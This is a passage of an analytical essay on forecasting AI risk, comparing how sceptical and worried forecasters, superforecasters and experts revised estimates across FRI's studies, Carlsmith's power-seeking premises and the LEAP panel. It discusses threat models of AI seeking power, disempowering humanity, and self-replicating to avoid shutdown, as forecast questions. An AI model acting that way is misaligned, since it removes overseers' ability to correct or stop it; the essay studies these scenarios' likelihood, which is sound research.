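| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell slightly. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, so there is little sign that two months of good arguments moved the group in either direction. In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 5.8 to 5.3 in log odds, mostly because the worried group's median fell.

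News seems to have influenced participants more than the debate did. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave this reaction as the reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing down AI research now looked more feasible. Only one of the six gave a reason resembling a point from the debate, namely a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

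This fits poorly with a simple version of the disposition hypothesis, in which argument-driven forecasters respond less to events. Some of them responded within weeks to concrete evidence about whether society would take the danger seriously, a premise they had been unsure about. A study of reactions to AI's growing abilities alone would have missed this response.

Each side could summarise most of the other's case. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics' account of the worried position omits the worried participants' first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics did list fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and reckless incentives. They may have understood each step of the argument without seeing why anyone would start by expecting failure.

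### How FRI scored the cruxes

FRI and the participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four others. For each event C, a participant estimated the probability of C and the probability of U, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, if C happened. FRI then calculated the probability of U that the participant's estimates implied if C did not happen.

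FRI scored each question by its value of information (VOI), the expected change in a person's own estimate. The score is equivalent to this formula:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p × log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D measures how much a forecaster gains on a logarithmic scoring rule by moving from q to p, if p is right. An increase from 0.1% to 0.2% scores lower than one from 15% to 18%, but it is a larger share of what the forecaster would gain from knowing the outcome for certain (about 5% compared with 0.8%). In FRI's example, Alice's estimate of U is 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. Otherwise, her estimate would fall to 15.7%. The question of whether AI will show this ability scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether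 the catastrophe happens would score 0.217, so the question provides 2.1% of that information, which makes it a strong crux by this study's standards.

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions, with the worried group's first in each cell. These questions are all about events before 2030, except the one on economic growth, which runs to 2070.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of an oracle's information |
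|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0% |
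| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% | 0.29% / 0% |
| The economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.50% | 19.8% / 0.10% | 8.93% / 0.02% |

The sceptics were more doubtful than the worried group about some of AI's abilities, but not all. They gave AI twice the chance that the worried group did of solving a famous mathematics problem by 2030, and a slightly higher chance (70% against 65%) on the question about coding. They were more doubtful about robots, and far more doubtful about explosive growth and the METR finding. They were also much less likely to expect governments to require safety tests before companies release a model (10% against 80%).

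A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people's estimates should be once they know the answer to a question. The METR question scored highest among those due by 2030. Its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The two groups' answers explain why the effect is so small. The sceptics almost ruled out the METR finding, and even a tenfold rise from 0.1% would take their median only to 1%. The worried group's case never depended on a single test, so their median would be about 25% after a positive finding and 23% after a negative one. A positive finding would matter much more in log odds, where the gap between the medians would be 3.5, compared with 5.7 after a negative finding.

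Rosenberg and colleagues suggest further reasons. 2030 may be too soon to settle a question about 2100, and there may be better cruxes that nobody in the project thought of. The two sides may also interpret the same question differently. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory result that only technically meets the definition.

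It would be strange if a single question could close most of the gap, because two people who agreed that one event by 2030 would decide the matter, and agreed how likely it was, would already have similar estimates. Evidence could therefore still bring the two sides together, but the weak cruxes suggest that it would take several surprising results. FRI did not ask how participants would respond to combinations of results.

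### Later dates and milder outcomes

The collaboration defined existential catastrophe very narrowly. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would not count if the 80 million survivors rebuilt, and neither would a future in which AI systems ruled over a large and reasonably wealthy human population. One of the worried participants who lowered their estimate did so after shifting some probability from catastrophe to that kind of takeover. The sceptics, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, could therefore still have been quite worried about other outcomes that most people would consider terrible.

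FRI checked this with a broader question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%. The gap in log odds was 3.8, compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe, so the definition accounts for some, but not most, of the disagreement.

When FRI asked about the next thousand years, the two sides nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That reading is fair, but the question extends the deadline by more than nine centuries and adds outcomes in which nobody dies, so it is unclear how much of the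 agreement comes from each change.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet the sceptics thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They evidently expected centuries to pass between that point and AI displacing humans. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. FRI lists the reasons for this interval as an open question.

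These long-run answers suggest that sceptics do not distrust all theoretical arguments about AI. No historical frequency gives a 30% chance that AI will devastate humanity within a thousand years, so anyone who gives that answer is presumably relying on some argument about what powerful AI would do. However, people may instead give middling numbers for the year 3000 because anything could happen by then.

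Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement often comes from different worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived. A reader of FRI's summary pointed instead to the burden of proof, which falls on whoever predicts a break with history.

Another reader accepted this but thought it did little to help the worried side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. This reader added that if such an argument fails to persuade a group of people chosen for their accuracy, that is a strong sign the argument is not good enough. The weak point of this reply is that those people proved their accuracy on questions that were settled within months.

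### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's premises

In the collaboration, sceptics could reject the argument for AI risk as a whole, but Good Judgment's project made that harder. In September 2022, it had 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, review Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk and give a probability for each of the report's six premises. The superforecasters first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the review.

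The report concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power works. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them are about what happens by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters together, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
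| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
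| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **All six, multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Direct estimate of the whole** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters found the first half of Carlsmith's argument more convincing than he did. Their 2023 figures give the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. For the last three premises, the combined probability is 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Most of the difference in the last three comes from the fifth premise, where the figures differ by a factor of eight.

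If the skeptics distrusted theory in general, they would be expected to doubt the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, which is as theoretical as anything in the argument. They gave it 58%. They doubted a later step, that a trillion-dollar disaster would keep growing until people could no longer stop it. That depends at least as much on how well people respond to disasters as on AI, so their doubt fits the idea that the two sides disagree about how fragile the world is.

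The 2023 medians multiply to 0.2%, but the group's direct estimate was five times as high. The product of the medians need not match the median direct estimate, but some individuals' answers showed the same kind of gap. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.007%, but their direct estimate was 5%. Critics of long chains of premises call this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, so each further step lowers the total too much. Going through the argument step by step may therefore have made the superforecasters look more sceptical than they were.

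The last premise is also partly a moral judgement, as Carlsmith pointed out. If the superforecasters had also given it 95%, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5%. Their direct estimates from 2022 ranged from almost zero to 15%. Two of the three highest, as well as the lowest, came from people whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two rounds. Over that period, the superforecasters' median for the first premise rose from 67.5% to 80%, and their direct estimate for the whole argument roughly tripled, but their median for the fifth premise fell by more than half. This looks like an early case of people accepting that strong AI is closer without thinking humans are more likely to be defeated. However, the group had also grown and begun to discuss the questions, so the change may have little to do with the new systems.

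Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters separately about AGI. Their median forecast was a 12% chance that it would arrive by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that people would lose control of it and that this would end humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. That is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's whole argument because it assumes that AGI arrives and covers another 130 years.

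Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on such long-range questions. He had also already expected many thoughtful people to give lower estimates than his. But he admitted that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, so by the rules of probability their low numbers had to make him somewhat less worried.

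## Forecasts that have come due: how surprised each group was

Evidence can raise a group's estimate of AI risk only to the extent that it surprises the group, so forecasts that have come due show how much more worried each group could have become.

### The AI questions of 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, including for four measures of AI progress. Three are standard tests for AI systems, called benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, and one divided by that probability, which is the largest factor by which the outcome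 could have raised an estimate of risk.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Largest possible rise, superforecasters | Largest possible rise, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 11-fold | 5-fold |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 14-fold | 4-fold |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 43-fold | 12-fold |

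Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had two to four times as much room to raise their estimates.

The limits are very loose, though. A 43-fold rise would take the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.38% to about 17%. To justify that rise, a superforecaster would have to believe that AI wins an early olympiad medal in every future where it later causes human extinction.

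The same figures are stronger evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 65. But a general, faster-than-expected improvement in language models largely explains all four results, so the right factor is probably much closer to that of a single question. Even a factor of 4 would raise an observer's confidence in the experts' view from 50% to 80%.

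The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he did, it would surprise the superforecasters more than any outcome so far.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

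The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, but they offset this by being more accurate on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but the faster change occurred only in AI.

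Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula in particular was poorly suited to AI after 2022.

FRI then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

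The more accurate participants did not tend towards one view of the long-run risks, as they should have if accuracy on short-run questions carried over to long-run ones. The superforecasters' errors on benchmarks therefore don't show that they are probably wrong about catastrophe, nor does a good record on short-run questions make a superforecaster's low estimate of AI risk more credible.

The result does not prove that forecasting accuracy and AI risk estimates are unrelated. A score over 38 mixed questions would hide the skill of someone who forecasts AI well but hydrogen prices badly. One could instead correlate AI risk estimates with accuracy on the four AI outcomes alone. However, progress was fast on all four, so the most accurate people would be those who in 2022 expected fast progress. A positive correlation would then show only that people who expect powerful AI soon also worry about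 it more, which is unsurprising.

### The panel that began in 2025

In June 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, a much broader group than the XPT's experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. Since their forecasts were similar, both groups were about equally surprised when AI progressed faster than they had forecast. FRI's broader recruitment may partly explain the agreement.

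AI soon exceeded several forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert thought AI would solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public thought it would solve 50%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

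Todd, a panel member, forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. That was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% a year before the deadline.

Forecasters did little better when predicting only months ahead. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes four times out of five. When LEAP surveyed forecasters about it in April and May 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase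 from 1.5 hours was more than four-fifths of the rise the experts expected by the end of the year.

Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share, so the margin over the forecast is less certain than the speed of growth.

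Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People who judge AI by its economic effects therefore had much less reason to be surprised than those who judge it by its test performance.

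Some forecasters were hardly surprised by AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a set of forecasts for that year. The median forecast was basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It was fairly close on two other benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Anyone who held those median forecasts learned little from most of the year's scores.

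*AI 2027* was at the fast end of the forecasts, with a scenario of extremely rapid progress. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted, though it put the leading company's revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion a year, well below the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was earning. On balance, this is a mild reason for a forecaster who expected that scenario to lengthen their timelines.

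People attributed their misses to mistakes that argument-driven forecasters and base-rate reasoners can both make, and that have little to do with distrust of abstract argument. On Cybench, some forecasters did not extend the existing trend. Todd was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also admits he misjudged benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

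In its first survey, LEAP also asked which of three scenarios would best describe AI progress by 2030. The average expert gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities, and 23% to a rapid one. The results of 2026 have effectively ruled out the slow scenario. If the average expert drops it and keeps the other two in proportion, the rapid scenario rises from 23% to 32%. That rise is a fair estimate of the least this expert should have changed their mind about the speed of AI progress.

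### Two famous problems in one autumn

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the experts' figure for 2030 as 20%.

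The first solution came about a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. This settles the problem in one of the forms the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once, and they finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

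A 60% chance by 2040 was a reasonable forecast of whether this would happen, but the date surprised the experts. If they had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given it only about a 4% chance of happening in the first year. An event with a 4% chance could raise an estimate of risk as much as 25-fold, whereas one with a 60% chance could not double it.

The surprise did not follow the usual division between the two sides. In FRI's 2023 study, the sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the worried participants had, so they had less reason to be surprised. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd also cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was around 2054.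 Neither side expected the mathematics results, so if they narrow the dispute over risk, it will have to be because the two sides interpret them differently.

### A stated update meets the event

People with room to raise an estimate won't necessarily raise it. A 2025 study of biological risk offers a partial check, because participants said how much a particular AI ability would raise their estimate, and an AI system turned out to have that ability already.

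In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This is a far smaller disaster than the catastrophes in the XPT. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance, or 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers, so there was no sign that they would respond less than the experts to this kind of evidence.

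These two figures imply that the condition had at most a 20% chance of being met in time, since a higher chance would have required a forecast above 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Anyone who shared the median expert's views should have raised their forecast to about 1.5% after learning this.

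A later FRI study suggests that forecasters in general did not raise their risk estimates. After August 2025, the institute surveyed a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median risk for 2028 of 0.3%, the same as before, although the new question was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

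The two panels were made up of different people, so the results don't show that the first panel failed to update as it had predicted. Some of the second panel may not have heard of the o3 result, and others may have been counting on safeguards, which the first panel thought could cancel most of the added risk. Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because someone who imagines AI matching expert virologists in the 2030s probably imagines a system with many other advanced abilities. When a model passes the test years early without those abilities, the result is less alarming than the forecaster had assumed. The sceptics' stated responses in FRI's 2023 study may be unreliable for the same reason.

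The second panel also saw evidence that AI was less dangerous than its members had thought. In a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, while virologists had expected 40% and 30%.

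Of the 65 participants who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The reassuring surprise lowered the median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how estimates would change if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median answer was a rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That is a smaller increase than the first panel gave for a test of troubleshooting skill, even though success in a laboratory seems closer to the actual danger.

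The range of estimates also became much narrower in the follow-up. By then, participants had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and either could have caused the narrowing. In the XPT, reading other people's forecasts had done little to bring the two sides closer on AI, which is some reason to think the trial's results were the cause.

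## The same people asked twice: the expert panel of 2025 and 2026

FRI can ask LEAP's panelists the same question again to see whether individuals changed their minds, which it can't see from its two biosecurity panels. It first did this in spring 2026, repeating a question it had asked about nine months earlier on how much AI would change the world by 2040.

### How the panel works

Of LEAP's 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. FRI recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment, without regard to their views on AI. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting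 site.

FRI sends out five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that FRI pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accurate forecasts and good written reasons. In the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, while the median expert spent 44.

LEAP's experts represent argument-driven forecasters less well than the XPT's experts did. Only 14% of the people FRI invited had ties to effective altruism, even on a generous definition. Among those who answered the first survey, 28% had such ties, but FRI corrects for this by giving their answers less weight. In a group this broad, many experts probably reason from base rates.

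A matched panel is still the strongest design available, since nobody can randomly assign people to a world with or without ChatGPT. Someone who reads a question in an unusual way will probably read it that way both times, so that reading has little effect on the change between their answers.

### AI's expected impact by 2040

The repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

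Panellists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. The average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities, is a person's expected level. Moving 39 percentage points of probability up by one level, for example, raises it by 0.39. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
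| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The table includes 264 experts and superforecasters. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters' average rose faster than the experts', though both rose. By spring 2026, the superforecasters had roughly reached the experts' level from the previous summer. In 2025 their average was slightly closer to the public's than to the experts', but by 2026 it was much closer to the experts'.

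The levels people thought most likely also shifted. Among experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38%) and "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%). FRI calls the superforecasters' change more pronounced, but these figures alone don't establish that, because they show only that the superforecasters' share for "century" rose by at least five points, from at most 38% in 2025.

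FRI found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

The averages are roughly what the disposition hypothesis predicts for forecasts of AI's impact, with a large rise on the base-rate side and a small rise on the argument-driven side. They also fit the idea that the two sides hold different background theories, because the superforecasters had more reason to be surprised. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Simple stubbornness explains the averages poorly, at least for the superforecasters.

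Members of the public had underestimated AI progress about as badly as the superforecasters, but they hardly changed their estimates of AI risk. One plausible reason is that many of them never learned how far AI had exceeded their forecasts, while superforecasters follow such developments closely and are used to correcting themselves when a forecast fails. If so, the difference between the groups is due partly to attention and practice, and less to trust in abstract argument.

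### Other reasons the gap might have narrowed

FRI's summary includes no test of whether the superforecasters' larger rise could be due to chance, but a rough one is possible. If individual changes followed a bell curve, the 74% figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At most 60 of the 264 people were superforecasters. On these assumptions, each group's rise is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so both groups very probably raised their forecasts. The difference between the two rises is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven, so it is much less clear that the superforecasters raised their forecasts more than the experts did.

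Both groups also contain both kinds of reasoner, so comparing the group averages understates any difference between the two kinds. If 80% of the superforecasters and 50% of the experts reason from base rates, and each kind of reasoner moved by the same amount in both groups, the averages imply that base-rate reasoners' estimates rose by 0.52 and argument-driven forecasters' estimates fell by 0.12. The fall is probably an artefact of the assumed shares.

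Regression to the mean, the drift of extreme answers towards the middle, is a weak explanation for the narrowing, because FRI did not pick LEAP's members for extreme opinions. It would also have lowered the experts' average, which instead rose. Months of answering questions about AI did not simply make everyone expect more from it either, since the public answered the same surveys.

It is harder to rule out that the superforecasters copied the experts. FRI publishes the results of each survey, so the superforecasters could see that the experts expected more from AI. Some may have adjusted their answers for that reason, which would be sensible if they thought the experts knew more. But copying alone would not have raised the experts' average, and reading each other's forecasts had little effect on forecasts in the XPT.

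Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by another 4% by the third. The matched comparison excludes dropouts from both rounds, so their departure cannot itself change the averages. It could still matter if they would have changed their minds more than those who stayed. At least 204 of the 264 matched people were experts, so at most 135 experts are missing. For the experts as a whole to have risen as much as the superforecasters, the missing ones would need an average rise of about 0.68, which seems unlikely because it is more than three times the rise among those who stayed.

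A more serious limitation is that the panel started late. FRI first asked the question between June and August 2025, when panelists had already had years to react to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and months to react to the first reasoning models. If the superforecasters made their biggest adjustment in 2023, LEAP's data don't include it. The second round closed in May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so the data don't include any reaction to those either.

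Nine months is too short to establish a trend. The remaining gap would close in about eight more months at the same pace, but one increase in response to surprising news is no reason to expect another.

### Superforecasters level with the experts, or ahead

FRI asked about timelines in the same 2026 survey. By then, the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did.

One question was when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

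Another question concerned AGI, which FRI defined strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panellists forecast whether more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of this at about 80%. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

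These dates are easy to misread because they assume that a majority does come to agree before 2100. Someone with the median expert's answers gives that an 80% chance. If agreement does come, they give it a 50% chance of coming by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Assuming the probability rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% around 2058.

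The lead is new, as far as LEAP's own reports show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from November and December 2025, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts still tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. For example, the median expert expected at least three companies with five or fewer employees to each be worth $10 billion by 2032, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2033.

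However, FRI asked different questions in the two surveys, and superforecasters may have been ahead on eight-hour software tasks all along. The timelines suggest that little disagreement about speed remained by 2026. Only the Richter-scale question shows how the same people's answers changed.

### Predicting the panel's opinion

The AGI question was about when the panel would say AGI exists, which is slightly different from when it actually exists. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2042 but thinks their colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2047. The three-year difference between the groups could therefore reflect different views of the panel as well as of AI.

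FRI had already had trouble with a question of this type. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. But in an early version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the average answers as probabilities.

Two readers objected that the share of a panel that will choose a scenario is different from the chance that the scenario comes true. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Their average forecast of the panel's vote is then 24%, which is 20% of 80% plus 80% of 10%. That is close to their 20% estimate, but with other assumptions about the panel it could be far from it.

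The question was also long and easy to misread, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The "best match" may still be a poor one, since there were only three descriptions to choose from. One of the readers added that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included robots that could load a dishwasher in some modern homes.

FRI defended the basic approach on the grounds that, although people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, it can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them well. Karger also thought it useful to ask a stubborn forecaster what others would conclude. He argued that the problem had little effect on the paper's main findings, which rested on several questions. FRI still corrected the paper's wording, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

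The correction means that neither this 23% nor the 28% for the slow scenario reliably measures how likely experts thought each scenario was. Any calculation based on those figures is also unreliable, including the rise from 23% to 32% when the slow scenario is ruled out. The Richter-scale result is more reliable, because if a panellist misread that question the same way twice, both levels would be wrong but the change between them could still be about right.

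### More impact, for better or worse

A higher level on the Richter scale does not imply more danger. Electricity is at Level 8, and a superforecaster who moved AI from the level of credit cards to that of electricity may just expect larger benefits.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts. When FRI asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 70% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. About half of the superforecasters and 68% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

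Human extinction caused by AI would presumably belong at Level 10. In 2026 the superforecasters gave this level an average of 8.5% and the experts 11%. But Level 10 also includes futures in which AI transforms the world and people flourish, and FRI's published averages don't separate the good futures from the bad ones.

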